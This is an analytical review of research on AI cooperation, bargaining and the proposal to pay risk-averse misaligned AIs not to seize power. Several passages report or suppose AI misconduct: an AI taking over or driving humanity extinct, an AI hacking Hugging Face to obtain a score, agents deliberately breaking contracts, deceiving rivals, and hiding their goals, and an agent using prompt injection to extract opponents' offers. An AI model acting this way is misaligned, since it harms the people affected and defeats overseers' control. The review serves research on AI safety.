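A salary gives a misaligned AI money to use against people, and training it to want money may strengthen a dangerous drive. Forethought replies that AIs will probably want resources anyway, because resources help with almost any goal. AIs that run companies and advise leaders will also have far more power than they could buy with 10 cents a day. Their risk aversion would also keep them from making the risky investments that could turn their pay into a fortune.

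The same preferences that let developers buy an AI's cooperation cheaply would let a criminal or a rival AI do so too. Forethought expects the AI to trust its developers more than an outsider, whose offer might be a trap. If the AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay $394 and the outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, the outsider cannot outbid them, however much it offers. But if the AI thought the outsider was 60% likely to pay, about $180 would be enough to outbid the developers. Developers would therefore have to remain the payer the AI considers most reliable.

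Training an AI to be cautious could also give it unwanted traits, just as training a model in one narrow bad habit can make it misbehave more widely. Forethought suggests that risk-averse characters in the training data may be content and unambitious, but may also be timid or full of regret. It recommends testing for such traits and adding documents about admirable cautious characters if necessary. Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in the stated desire for power of the four models they tested.

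An AI that fears catastrophe might seize control to prevent one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe. A successful takeover would prevent it, and a payment would let the AI soften it. If a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success, it leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the AI instead cooperates and has a 51% chance of being paid, the chance of a catastrophe it can't soften is 0.20 × 0.49, or 9.8%. Forethought shows that the AI prefers to cooperate, because softening a catastrophe is worth almost as much to it as preventing one.

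The argument is weaker when the AI cares about something much larger than its salary. An AI that wanted only to maximise human welfare, and was very averse to risk in welfare, might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent that future. Payment helps only if the AI expects to receive and spend the money even in that future. If it thinks the chance of this is 90%, it will tolerate an instruction that raises the risk about tenfold, but to tolerate a thousandfold increase it would have to think the chance is 99.9%. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. This seems the most serious problem on its list, because developers do not fully control which goals an AI ends up with.

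Cooperation also carries risk for an AI that cares about the distant future. Spending even a small salary could change who meets whom and which companies people found, with unpredictable effects on how many paperclips eventually exist. A successful takeover would remove that uncertainty. Forethought calculates that the added risk barely raises the payment needed for cooperation. If a successful takeover would bring the AI only 1,000 extra paperclips and each costs a dollar, the payment rises from $392.95 to $393.18.

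A reflective AI might decide that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything is absurd, and abandon the preference. Forethought replies that the preference is consistent, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off. Some kinds of risk aversion vanish when an agent considers many gambles together, but an AI with this kind would refuse a whole set of independent gambles if it would refuse each one alone. An AI with exactly this preference could therefore be stable, but a trained AI would only approximate it.

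In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter worried that a cautious schemer might avoid doing anything unusual, including making a deal that reveals its goals. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether payments would remove "warning shots", the failed rebellions that might alert people to the danger. The reply was that an AI paid to provide compelling evidence of its misalignment would alert people without the damage of a failed rebellion. The LessWrong commenter doubted that such evidence would persuade as many people as a failed takeover would. Even so, deliberately leaving AIs with a motive to rebel in order to get a warning seems reckless.

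### What risk aversion would do between rival AIs

Forethought's proposal covers deals between AIs and people. Bargaining theory suggests that risk aversion would also make two rival AIs more willing to settle, but neither Zhang's nor Dhoot's team tested this. In the earlier contest over 100 units of computing capacity, suppose that each AI's utility is the square root of the units it holds, which is a milder form of risk aversion than Forethought recommends. A has a 60% chance of winning the 80 units that survive a war, so its expected utility from war is 0.6 × √80 ≈ 5.37, the same as from a guaranteed 28.8 units. For B, the equivalent is 12.8 units. Both AIs would therefore prefer a split to war if it gave A between 28.8 and 87.2 units, compared with 48 to 68 units without risk aversion.

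The wider range also means the AIs can still settle when they misjudge their chances of winning. When A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put its own at 0.6, they together demanded 112 units and could not settle. With square-root utility, A would want at least 51.2 and B at least 28.8, a total of only 80. The same figures apply when the two chances come instead from the advantage of striking first.

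Shifts in power remain dangerous. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.2. After the shift, A would accept as little as 3.2 units and B as little as 51.2, so a peaceful deal could leave A with anything from 3.2 to 48.8. War today is worth 28.8 to A. Waiting is therefore better for A if it expects B to be generous, which was impossible when both were risk-neutral. But A still has a reason to strike first if it expects B to demand as much as its new strength allows.

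John Nash's standard bargaining model gives a more definite prediction. It assumes the two sides agree on the split that maximises the product of their gains in utility over what they would get without a deal. After the shift, A would get about 23 units under this split, so A would still attack. Risk aversion has only narrowed the gap between war and waiting from 22 units to about 6.

The same model shows why a developer might refuse to make its own AI risk-averse. Bargaining theorists have found that a more risk-averse party tends to get a worse deal, because it has more to fear if the talks fail. The effect on the original contest, before any shift in power, is substantial:

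| Who is risk-averse | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58 | 42 |
| Only A | 47 | 53 |
| Both | 59 | 41 |

A's developer loses about 11 units if it adopts the measure alone, but nothing if B's developer adopts it too. Developers therefore have a reason to adopt the measure together, but each then has a reason to abandon it secretly.

The strong risk aversion Forethought recommends would make acting alone far less attractive. With α = 0.01, A would take $92 in cash over a 60% chance of any fortune, so no owner would want it to negotiate over a data centre. The owner could structure the AI's pay so that it bargains as if it were risk-neutral, like the hedge fund trader, but then the range of acceptable splits would shrink back to 48–68. Strong risk aversion is therefore most useful when AIs are fighting for themselves, and does little to stop a war between AIs that faithfully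 serve competing owners.

Rivalry between AIs can also undermine their deals with people, so payments protect people much better when several leading developers offer them. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that its developers will pay as long as they remain in control, but thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival AI will take over first and end the payments. Its overall chance of payment is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%. If its own takeover has a 50% chance of success, no sum will persuade it to wait. McCluskey worried about this kind of pre-emptive takeover. If most rivals also accepted payments and the chance of a rival takeover fell to 10%, the chance of payment would rise to 85.5% and about $88 would be enough.

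### Wants that are already cheap to satisfy

Another proposal is for developers to look for unintended wants that an AI already has and satisfy those that require few resources. If an AI mainly wants high scores, for instance, they could give it high scores however well it performs, unless they catch it undermining their control. This needs no training in risk aversion, but developers have to find out what the AI wants, and it may hide this if it expects them to disapprove. It may also work less hard if its scores don't depend on its performance.

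Thornley applied this idea to the AI that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He guessed that nobody had offered the AI the score it was trying to get, and that it might not have hacked the company if somebody had. He thought OpenAI could test this quite easily. A successful test would support the idea for AIs at work, but an evaluation can't measure anything if it gives every model full marks on request.

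Satisfying wants that require few resources does nothing about an ambitious goal that the AI has hidden, and may even leave that goal with more influence over its behaviour. Risk aversion is meant to make small payments enough for AIs with ambitious goals too, but it depends on training that does not yet work reliably.

Developers could also try to give a misaligned AI other useful traits, such as a lack of spite or a slight concern for people. Even slight concern could matter a great deal, because an AI that controlled the universe could leave people the solar system and still achieve its other goals almost as fully. Simple traits like these may be easier to instil than the full range of human values. But if the AI's concern for people were too weak to prevent a takeover, they would depend on its goodwill, whereas a risk-averse AI that accepts payment leaves people in control.

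## Contracts and mediators compared with cooperative character

Most of the measures so far need a developer or owner who is willing to give an AI a suitable character and preserve it, even when a tougher agent would earn more. Some researchers would rather leave the agents' goals alone and change the rules of their interactions, so that even a selfish agent does best by cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, argue that moral prompts and fine-tuning help only if users and companies choose to use them, and that pressure to maximise individual payoffs tends to produce defection. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the example of a platform where agents from many companies buy services from one another. The platform's operator can set its rules but may have little control over the agents' goals.

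### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns an agent one more point, whatever the other does. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because breaking it still earns the extra point.

Under repetition, the same two agents keep playing without knowing which round will be the last. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, and each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 2 points per round, or 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average. An agent that defects in the first round gets 3 points, then 1 point in each later round. There are four later rounds on average, so its average total is 7. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more on average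 than defecting whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

With a reputation mechanism, each agent meets a new partner in every round and sees how that partner has treated others, much like ratings in an online marketplace. A partner that defected may have been cheating another agent or punishing one that had cheated, so a fuller version of the record also shows how those other agents had behaved.

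Mediation lets an agent hand its decision to an outside party that follows a plan announced in advance. The mediator might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 2 points by delegating and at most 1 by choosing its own move. If its partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for the agent, as a selfish agent would have done itself.

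A contract requires payments that depend on the agents' actions. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent who defects pays the other 2 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table shows the first agent's points.

| First agent | Second agent | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 1 |
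| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 2 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

Under the contract, an agent loses one point by defecting instead of gaining one, whatever the other agent does. The contract only moves points between the agents. Both have a reason to sign, because if either refuses, they play the original game, where each would end up with 1 point instead of 2.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every agent than the result of selfish play, each mechanism can make it stable, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation uses the fuller record. But universal defection remains stable too. If every agent expects the others to reject the contract, none gains by accepting it. The theorem therefore does not predict whether real agents will find the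 better outcome.

### What six models did with the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues used the same four kinds of social dilemma as *The Memory Curse*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning. Each model played with every other and was instructed to maximise its own points. Together, the models made more than 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the mediator's plan or the contract themselves and voted on which proposal to use.

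In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after simulated competition between the models.

| Mechanism | Average score | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
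| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, often cooperated. Earlier researchers had found that reasoning models cooperate less, but in this study the recent models that did not write out their reasoning defected too.

Contracts had the highest average, but the margin of error for mediation overlaps with those for contracts and repetition, so their order is uncertain. The advantage of contracts and mediation over reputation is clearer. The models used reputations badly, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their written reasoning. Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they make the changed incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to interpret a history.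 He also warns that the experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that reputation might work better if the agents first agreed on how to judge a record.

The models did not benefit equally from contracts. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. Claude's figure has a wide margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues observed that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Payments that encourage cooperation can also move much of the benefit to one side.

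The simulated competition started with equal numbers of each model and ran for 1,000 steps, with models that earned more becoming more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out because the others took advantage of its cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that defected or misunderstood the rules earned less and became rarer, so cooperation increased. This is good evidence that cooperation can survive competition when the rules reward cooperation.

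But the simulation changed only the mix of six existing models, and none of them learned anything during it. An agent trained specifically to profit from a contract system might find loopholes that these models never looked for. The program running the games also enforced every contract automatically and at no cost.

### Contracts with gaps

Contracts are harder to write when agents have to plan ahead. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each agent had plenty of chips in one colour and none in its partner's colour. They could promise to use their chips for each other's later moves, and could break those promises.

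When the game program carried out contracts automatically, the agents' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards that only one agent could cross without help, the gain went mainly to the weaker agent, whose average reward rose by 68%. The stronger agent did about as well as before, so it had little incentive to agree to the contract.

The researchers also tried contracts in ordinary language, with another model judging whether the agreement covered each move. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with automatic contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average slightly too few for both agents to finish. But agents with an ordinary-language contract made fewer additional trades, and when they refused a trade, they usually said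 the contract made it unnecessary. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if it discourages the informal cooperation that would have filled its gaps.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that some gaps in contracts are impossible to close. In one of their examples, two firms' AI agents share a software project. Suppose an agent's hard work takes 3 points from its own firm and gives each firm 2. If both agents work hard, each firm gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 point. But each agent's hard work changes its own firm's payoff by 2 − 3 = −1, so a selfish agent will do as little as it can. A contract could reward hard work if somebody could measure it. If outsiders can verify only that an agent contributed something, the contract has to treat hard work and minimal effort alike.

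Huang and colleagues' theorem concerns contracts that must apply the same terms to situations that call for different actions. If selfish agents then fail to choose the best action in some of those situations, every possible contract loses part of the achievable benefit. The theorem assumes much of what it proves, because one of its conditions is that no available contract makes the best outcome stable everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that the loss can disappear if a contract can cover every relevant fact or attach unlimited payments to the right result. The practical disagreement is over how often real contracts fall short of this. A common example is a contract that cannot cover effort because nobody can measure it.

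Agents that care about each other's welfare can avoid the loss. Huang and colleagues call them prosocial and describe them as maximising

own payoff + λ × everyone's total payoff,

where λ measures how much weight the agent gives to the group. In the software project, an agent's hard work lowers its own firm's payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1. It works hard if −1 + λ is positive, so λ must be greater than 1. Because the total includes the agent's own payoff, this means valuing the other firm's gains slightly more than half as much as its own firm's. Nobody has to observe the effort for this to work.

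### Does character add anything to a contract?

Huang and colleagues tested five models in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent also chose between high and low effort, which the contract could not cover. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some had instructions to maximise the group's total, and some had neither. The table gives average scores, out of 100, for reaching the best joint outcome.

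| Contract | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Ordinary language, not enforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Computer code, enforced | 39 | 87 | 100 |

With enforced contracts, agents told to be selfish cooperated 82% of the time on the action the contract covered, but scored only 39 because they often made little effort. In a simpler version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents fell from about 60 points to a statistically insignificant 16. This supports the theorem's explanation of why contracts fail.

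The prosocial agents' perfect scores are less impressive because the researchers told them to maximise the same total that the score measured. The middle column is more informative about ordinary models, which scored 9 without a contract and 89 with even an unenforced one. These agents seem to have needed an agreement to follow more than an enforcer or an instruction to care about the group. The paper's conclusion that developers must build prosocial agents therefore looks too strong for these games. Enforcement mattered mainly for the agents told to be selfish, but people would most want a contract for those agents.

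The same researchers extended GovSim, the fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, to include contracts. Moving from the least to the most prosocial setting kept the fishery going about four months longer on average. Enforced contracts did not increase the total catch. Agents often set limits well below what the lake could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was provably inefficient. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, but the program prevented it.

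Prosocial agents have the weakness that motivated the search for mechanisms. The researchers made the agents prosocial with a prompt, which an owner can delete, and they acknowledge that a single selfish agent in a prosocial group can cause a collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for prosociality before working together. Inspection might confirm that an instruction is present, but confirming that the agent will follow it when a lot is at stake would be much harder.

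### Agents that break the contracts they sign

In most of these experiments, a program carried out the contract or prevented violations, but *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) let agents break their contracts. Agents playing a customer and a caterer negotiated a contract in ordinary language, then alternated between payments and deliveries for 11 weeks. Depending on the version, ingredient prices could change, food could spoil and suppliers could deliver less than ordered. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

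The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but often on poor terms. In one version with highly unpredictable supplies, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models rarely negotiated contingencies, such as a lower payment after a short delivery. They included such clauses more often when told to, but this did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

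The researchers then gave the models prepared contracts and paired them with a program that kept each contract until the model broke it. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the food. It averaged 366 points, compared with 344 for a customer program that kept its contracts. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of the customers' violations and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate. Violations were about as common when the contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficulty was probably not the main cause.

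A final payment is a weak point because the customer expects no further deliveries. Telling models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced violations to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But with both instructions, customers' earnings fell towards those of the program that kept its contracts, and caterers' earnings fell well below them. An owner who cares only about profit would have a reason to remove the instructions.

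Sajja and colleagues conclude that agents will need real institutional incentives to keep their contracts. For a catering contract, a third party could hold the final payment until the food arrives, or a court could order the customer to pay. Both remedies work because the customer is weaker than the institution enforcing the contract.

### When nobody can make the strongest AI pay

The contract in the prisoner's dilemma depends on enforcement. Suppose an enforcer collects the 2-point payment with probability q. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2q points on average, while cooperating earns 2, so the contract deters defection only if q is above one half. A larger payment can make up for weak enforcement, unless q is zero. If q were 0.1, for example, a payment above 10 points would be enough, provided the defector had that much to lose.

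The same problem arises in the contest over 100 units. If A and B signed a contract that left A with 55 units, B could later use its growing strength to force A down to 16, gaining 39. To deter this, an enforcer would have to be able to impose a loss of at least 39 units on B after B has grown stronger. B could deposit 40 units with a third party now and agree to forfeit them if it breaks the contract, but this helps only if B cannot later seize the deposit.

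*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also describes "hard" commitments, which remove an option instead of penalising it, as when an army burns its boats. A rising AI might make such a commitment by giving up equipment that it would need for an attack and could not quickly rebuild. Using a mediator still requires commitment, because an agent must be unable to take back a decision it has delegated. *Conditional Recall* (2025) also points out that mediators may act strategically.

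Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out what enforcement requires when one party is an AI and the other is humanity. People can influence an AI that doesn't care about them only if it needs something from them or they can impose costs on it. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without people's help, and γ the fraction of its maximum output that people could destroy if bargaining failed. If x is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before AI, the AI will agree to give them more than this only if

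x < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need a tenth of them to match their earlier standard of living. If the AI no longer needs people, θ is 1 and γ must be greater than 0.1 for people to get an acceptable deal. They could get one if they were able to destroy a fifth of the AI's output (γ = 0.2). But if the AI became ten times as productive and people could do no more damage than before, γ would fall to 0.02 and they could not. The AI might still offer them a peaceful agreement, but it would leave them worse off than if AI had never existed.

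*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of people's position in what it calls "a world of statelessness". If several AIs compete, people can flee from one that takes too much. If people are trapped with a single AI, they can threaten to produce only enough to survive, which makes theft unprofitable. Both checks assume that the AI wants what people produce. In Mohseni's terms, they keep θ below 1, and they disappear once the AI can do everything itself. Mohseni notes that Peter Salib and Goldstein, who argue for giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, also exclude the most capable AIs from their argument for this reason.

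Contracts between AIs could last longer if no single AI were stronger than the rest combined. In the 100-unit contest, other AIs might together impose a loss of 39 units on B even if A could not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which the United States has AI powerful enough to overwhelm other countries. It suggests that an agreement between several countries may restrain them more strongly than one country's promise, and raises the question of whether preserving a balance of AI capabilities would be a better way to prevent war. But a balance is hardest to preserve when power shifts quickly, which is also when AIs have the most reason to attack.

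Mohseni argues that once people can neither help nor harm an AI, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before. The required concern grows with the AI's capability if the AI always has a use for more resources. In his model, the AI gives weight α to people's welfare and 1 − α to its own output. It would leave people the tenth of resources they need only if α were at least 0.73 at a capability of 10, or 0.96 at a capability of 100. These thresholds depend on the units, but with any units they approach 1 as capability increases.

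This conflicts with the hope that an AI with even slight concern for people would leave them the solar system. Which view is right depends on how much the AI would value the resources it gave up. Mohseni assumes that AIs gain more from each unit of resources as they become more capable. But an AI trained to be strongly risk-averse about resources would gain almost nothing from the last tenth of them, so a small amount of concern could still protect people after contracts had stopped working.

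Mohseni also finds that concern for people may not last without outside pressure. If AI variants that keep more for themselves spread faster, aligned AIs remain common only while somebody reliably penalises the misaligned ones. In CoopEval, the game program did this by enforcing contracts. In the real world, developers could retire misaligned models and customers could stop using them, but only while the AIs still depend on those two groups.

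## Whether cooperative agents are exploited in negotiation

If cooperative agents get worse deals when negotiating with tougher ones, their owners have a reason to replace them, and cooperation could disappear without anyone deciding to abandon it.

### Why users might abandon a cooperative agent

Suppose agents play the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval* (2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 and 0 if only one defects) once with random partners, a fraction x of whom always cooperate. A cooperative agent earns 2x on average. A defector earns

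3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x,

which is exactly 1 point more, whatever x is. If 90% of partners cooperate, for example, the cooperator averages 1.8 points and the defector 2.8. Users who pick the agent that earns most will therefore switch to defectors until everyone earns 1 point instead of 2.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this process with 512 users. Each user chose one of three small models and told it to put either itself or the group first. The model wrote a strategy and turned it into a program. The programs then played social dilemmas in groups of 4 or 64, and the only information they received was how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

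After each generation of games, every user looked at one other user's earnings and might copy that user's model and instruction. Earnings influenced this choice only mildly, since the chance of copying was 50% when the two had earned the same and even the largest possible gap would have raised it to only 73%. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations, where 0% welfare is the lowest total the players could earn and 100% is the highest.

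| Game | Users who put the group first, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users who put the group first, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Cooperators lose more in a large group. In the public goods game, the program doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a player who gives 1 unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. Some small groups also happen to consist entirely of cooperators, and they do so well that other users copy them.

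The simulation supports the selection argument for large, anonymous groups, such as thousands of assistants that overload the same online service. It is weaker evidence about negotiation, where an agent usually knows who it is dealing with and can talk to them. Willis and colleagues also left out brand loyalty and switching costs, although Hammond and colleagues consider how quickly users adopt and discard agents crucial for predicting such outcomes.

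### Cooperating only with partners that cooperate

The selection argument depends on cooperative agents treating every partner alike, but a conditional cooperator stops cooperating if its partner defects. In the earlier repeated game with an 80% chance of another round, two conditional cooperators earn 10 points each. A defector paired with a conditional cooperator earns 7 and its partner earns 4, while two defectors earn 5 each.

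If a share y of the agents are conditional cooperators, those cooperators average 4 + 6y points and defectors average 5 + 2y, so the cooperators do better once y exceeds one quarter. Above that share, users who choose the higher-earning type of agent make cooperation more common. But the first users to adopt cooperative agents earn less than users of defectors, unless the cooperative agents meet each other often.

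Experiments with pairs of agents are more encouraging than those with large groups. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) reports a tournament in which cooperative strategies written by language models did well and aggressive ones did poorly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found mixed results with newer models. Aggressive strategies took over in up to 77% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash when the starting population was unbalanced, while 70% of runs with GPT-5.4 Mini ended in cooperation under one prompt.

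Failing to react to defection can lower an agent's payoff. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) found that, against adversarial partners, models that kept cooperating earned 5.4 times less than models that were quick to defect. The experiment could not determine whether the models kept cooperating because of their safety training, size or design.

Conditional cooperation also depends on recognising defectors, which can pretend to be cooperative. Suppose the agents play only once, half of them are cooperators, and cooperators cooperate only with partners that look cooperative. Cooperators always look cooperative, and defectors do with probability f. Cooperators then average 1.5 − 0.5f points and defectors average 1 + f, so defectors do better if more than a third of them look cooperative.

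*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) describes agents that cooperate at first to build credibility, then gradually take more while still sounding cooperative. In its simulations, uncooperative behaviour could quickly destabilise a group. This gradual strategy would easily fool an agent that judges its partners by what they write or by the first few rounds.

Agents find it harder to pretend to be cooperative when others share information about their past behavior. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents told each other how their partners had behaved. Two agents added as attackers always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most models still earned more than the attackers because they compared reports and discounted the false ones. A larger group of attackers might be harder to detect.

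### What warmth gained in the MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held an online competition for negotiating agents. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for their agents, and every agent faced the others in a tournament. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) analysed the more than 180,000 negotiations that the agents completed.

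Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warm agents, which were friendly and showed empathy, tended to do better overall than cold or ruthless ones, although many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. The researchers judged the agents by how much value they created jointly, how much they claimed for themselves, what impression they left on the other side and how efficiently they negotiated. Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of the deals they reached. Dominant agents claimed more but were also more likely to end up without a deal.

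Suppose a ruthless agent gets 60 out of 100 units per deal, but half of its negotiations fail. It averages 30 units per negotiation. A warm agent that gets only 45 units per deal but reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations averages 40.5. If the other side had no alternative and had to accept 90% of the ruthless agent's deals too, the ruthless agent would average 54. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, similarly says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

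MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose designer told it that only winning mattered. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well at reaching deals, gaining value for itself and satisfying the other side.

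Therapist 2.0 shows why the competition is only partly reassuring. An agent can talk warmly without conceding much, and its friendliness may even persuade the other side to concede more, whereas cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma means giving up points. The competition is good evidence that hostility leads to fewer deals, but much weaker evidence about agents instructed to compromise.

The design also limits the conclusion about warmth itself. Participants wrote their own prompts, so those who chose warmth may have been better at designing agents in other ways. Agents had no memory of earlier dealings with an opponent, so deception could not damage an agent's reputation.

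Agents could also gain from technical attacks. An agent called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, sending its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, with a promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. This made it one of the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for its opponents' satisfaction, which lowered its overall score. Their dissatisfaction would not matter to a company that cared only about price.

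The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared a detailed analysis before each negotiation and hid it from its opponent. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, and only one other agent left its opponents more satisfied. Its success suggests that owners can protect a cooperative agent by keeping its limits private, without making it hostile.

### Alliances and betrayals in a game of conquest

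In another experiment, tougher and more deceptive agents won more often. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a game based on the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and the first to control its two secret target regions wins. Players can negotiate in private and send troops to help an opponent, but nothing enforces their promises.

The researchers used six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. They changed how an agent negotiated and compared it with unmodified agents from 162 starting positions:

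| Change to the agent | Games won | Negotiations with a deceptive message | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% | – | – |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% | – | 77.0% |
| Told to demand better terms | 30.9% | – | – |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% | – | – |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

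Agents that could not negotiate won only about half as often as those that could. Among agents that did negotiate, those told to take more or deceive more won more often. The deceptive agents still kept most of their promises. They may have won by choosing carefully which promises to break, or by misleading opponents in ways that did not involve a promise.

The gains are uncertain. The deception instruction brought the equivalent of 17 extra wins in 162 games, and the p-values for the three successful instructions were between 0.017 and 0.041. Because O'Neill and colleagues tested five changes, a strict correction for multiple tests would leave none of these gains significant. The three instructions all had effects in the same direction, though, which makes it less likely that chance explains all of them.

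Demanding better terms succeeded partly because the other agents kept agreeing. Agents instructed to do this closed 95.1% of their negotiations, about the same as before, while the share of deals they accepted without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5%. In the MIT competition, however, ruthless agents lost deals because opponents walked away. A cooperative agent therefore seems easiest to exploit when it prioritizes reaching an agreement over the terms.

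The game also rewards betrayal more than most business does. Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end, and the winner faces no later game in which its lies could hurt it. The gain from deception is also relative, since the four owners could not all win more often by telling their agents to deceive.

### Forty people against the same models

Forty students and academics played 82 games of *Cooperate to Compete*, each against three AI opponents. They won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the average AI agent from the same positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won 44.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human result.

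People abandoned more negotiations than the models did and rarely offered help. They promised to send troops 0.063 times per deal, compared with 0.382 times for the average agent. People could therefore take the models' support without returning it.

People kept 65.4% of their promises and the average agent kept 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro kept significantly more than people did, at 77.7%. But it also sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, more often than the average agent. Counting only broken promises would therefore make Gemini look unusually trustworthy and leave out much of its deception.

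### When the opponent knows that an agent will compromise

A disposition to compromise hurts an agent most when the other side knows about it. In the earlier contest over 100 units, splitting the gains from peace equally would give A 58. If B learns that A has instructions to accept anything above 48, the value of war to A, B can offer 49 and keep 51. Surrogate goals are designed to avoid this problem by leaving the agent as likely to give in as before, while risk aversion can make it worse.

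Developers could keep the instruction secret, but A's restraint cannot reassure a nervous rival that does not know about it. It may be better to disclose only that A will not strike first, and to let A refuse poor terms and defend itself. Even this would weaken A's bargaining position if A's share depended on the threat that it would attack.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told negotiating agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the parties' real preferences did.

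Exploiting a known willingness to compromise would probably be easier, because it takes only a low opening offer. Opening offers have a strong influence, which suggests that even current agents might be able to do this. Piche and colleagues trained selfish agents that learned by trial and error to exploit GPT-OSS-120B but to cooperate with a partner that reciprocated. Being predictable therefore seems dangerous mainly for an agent that does not retaliate.

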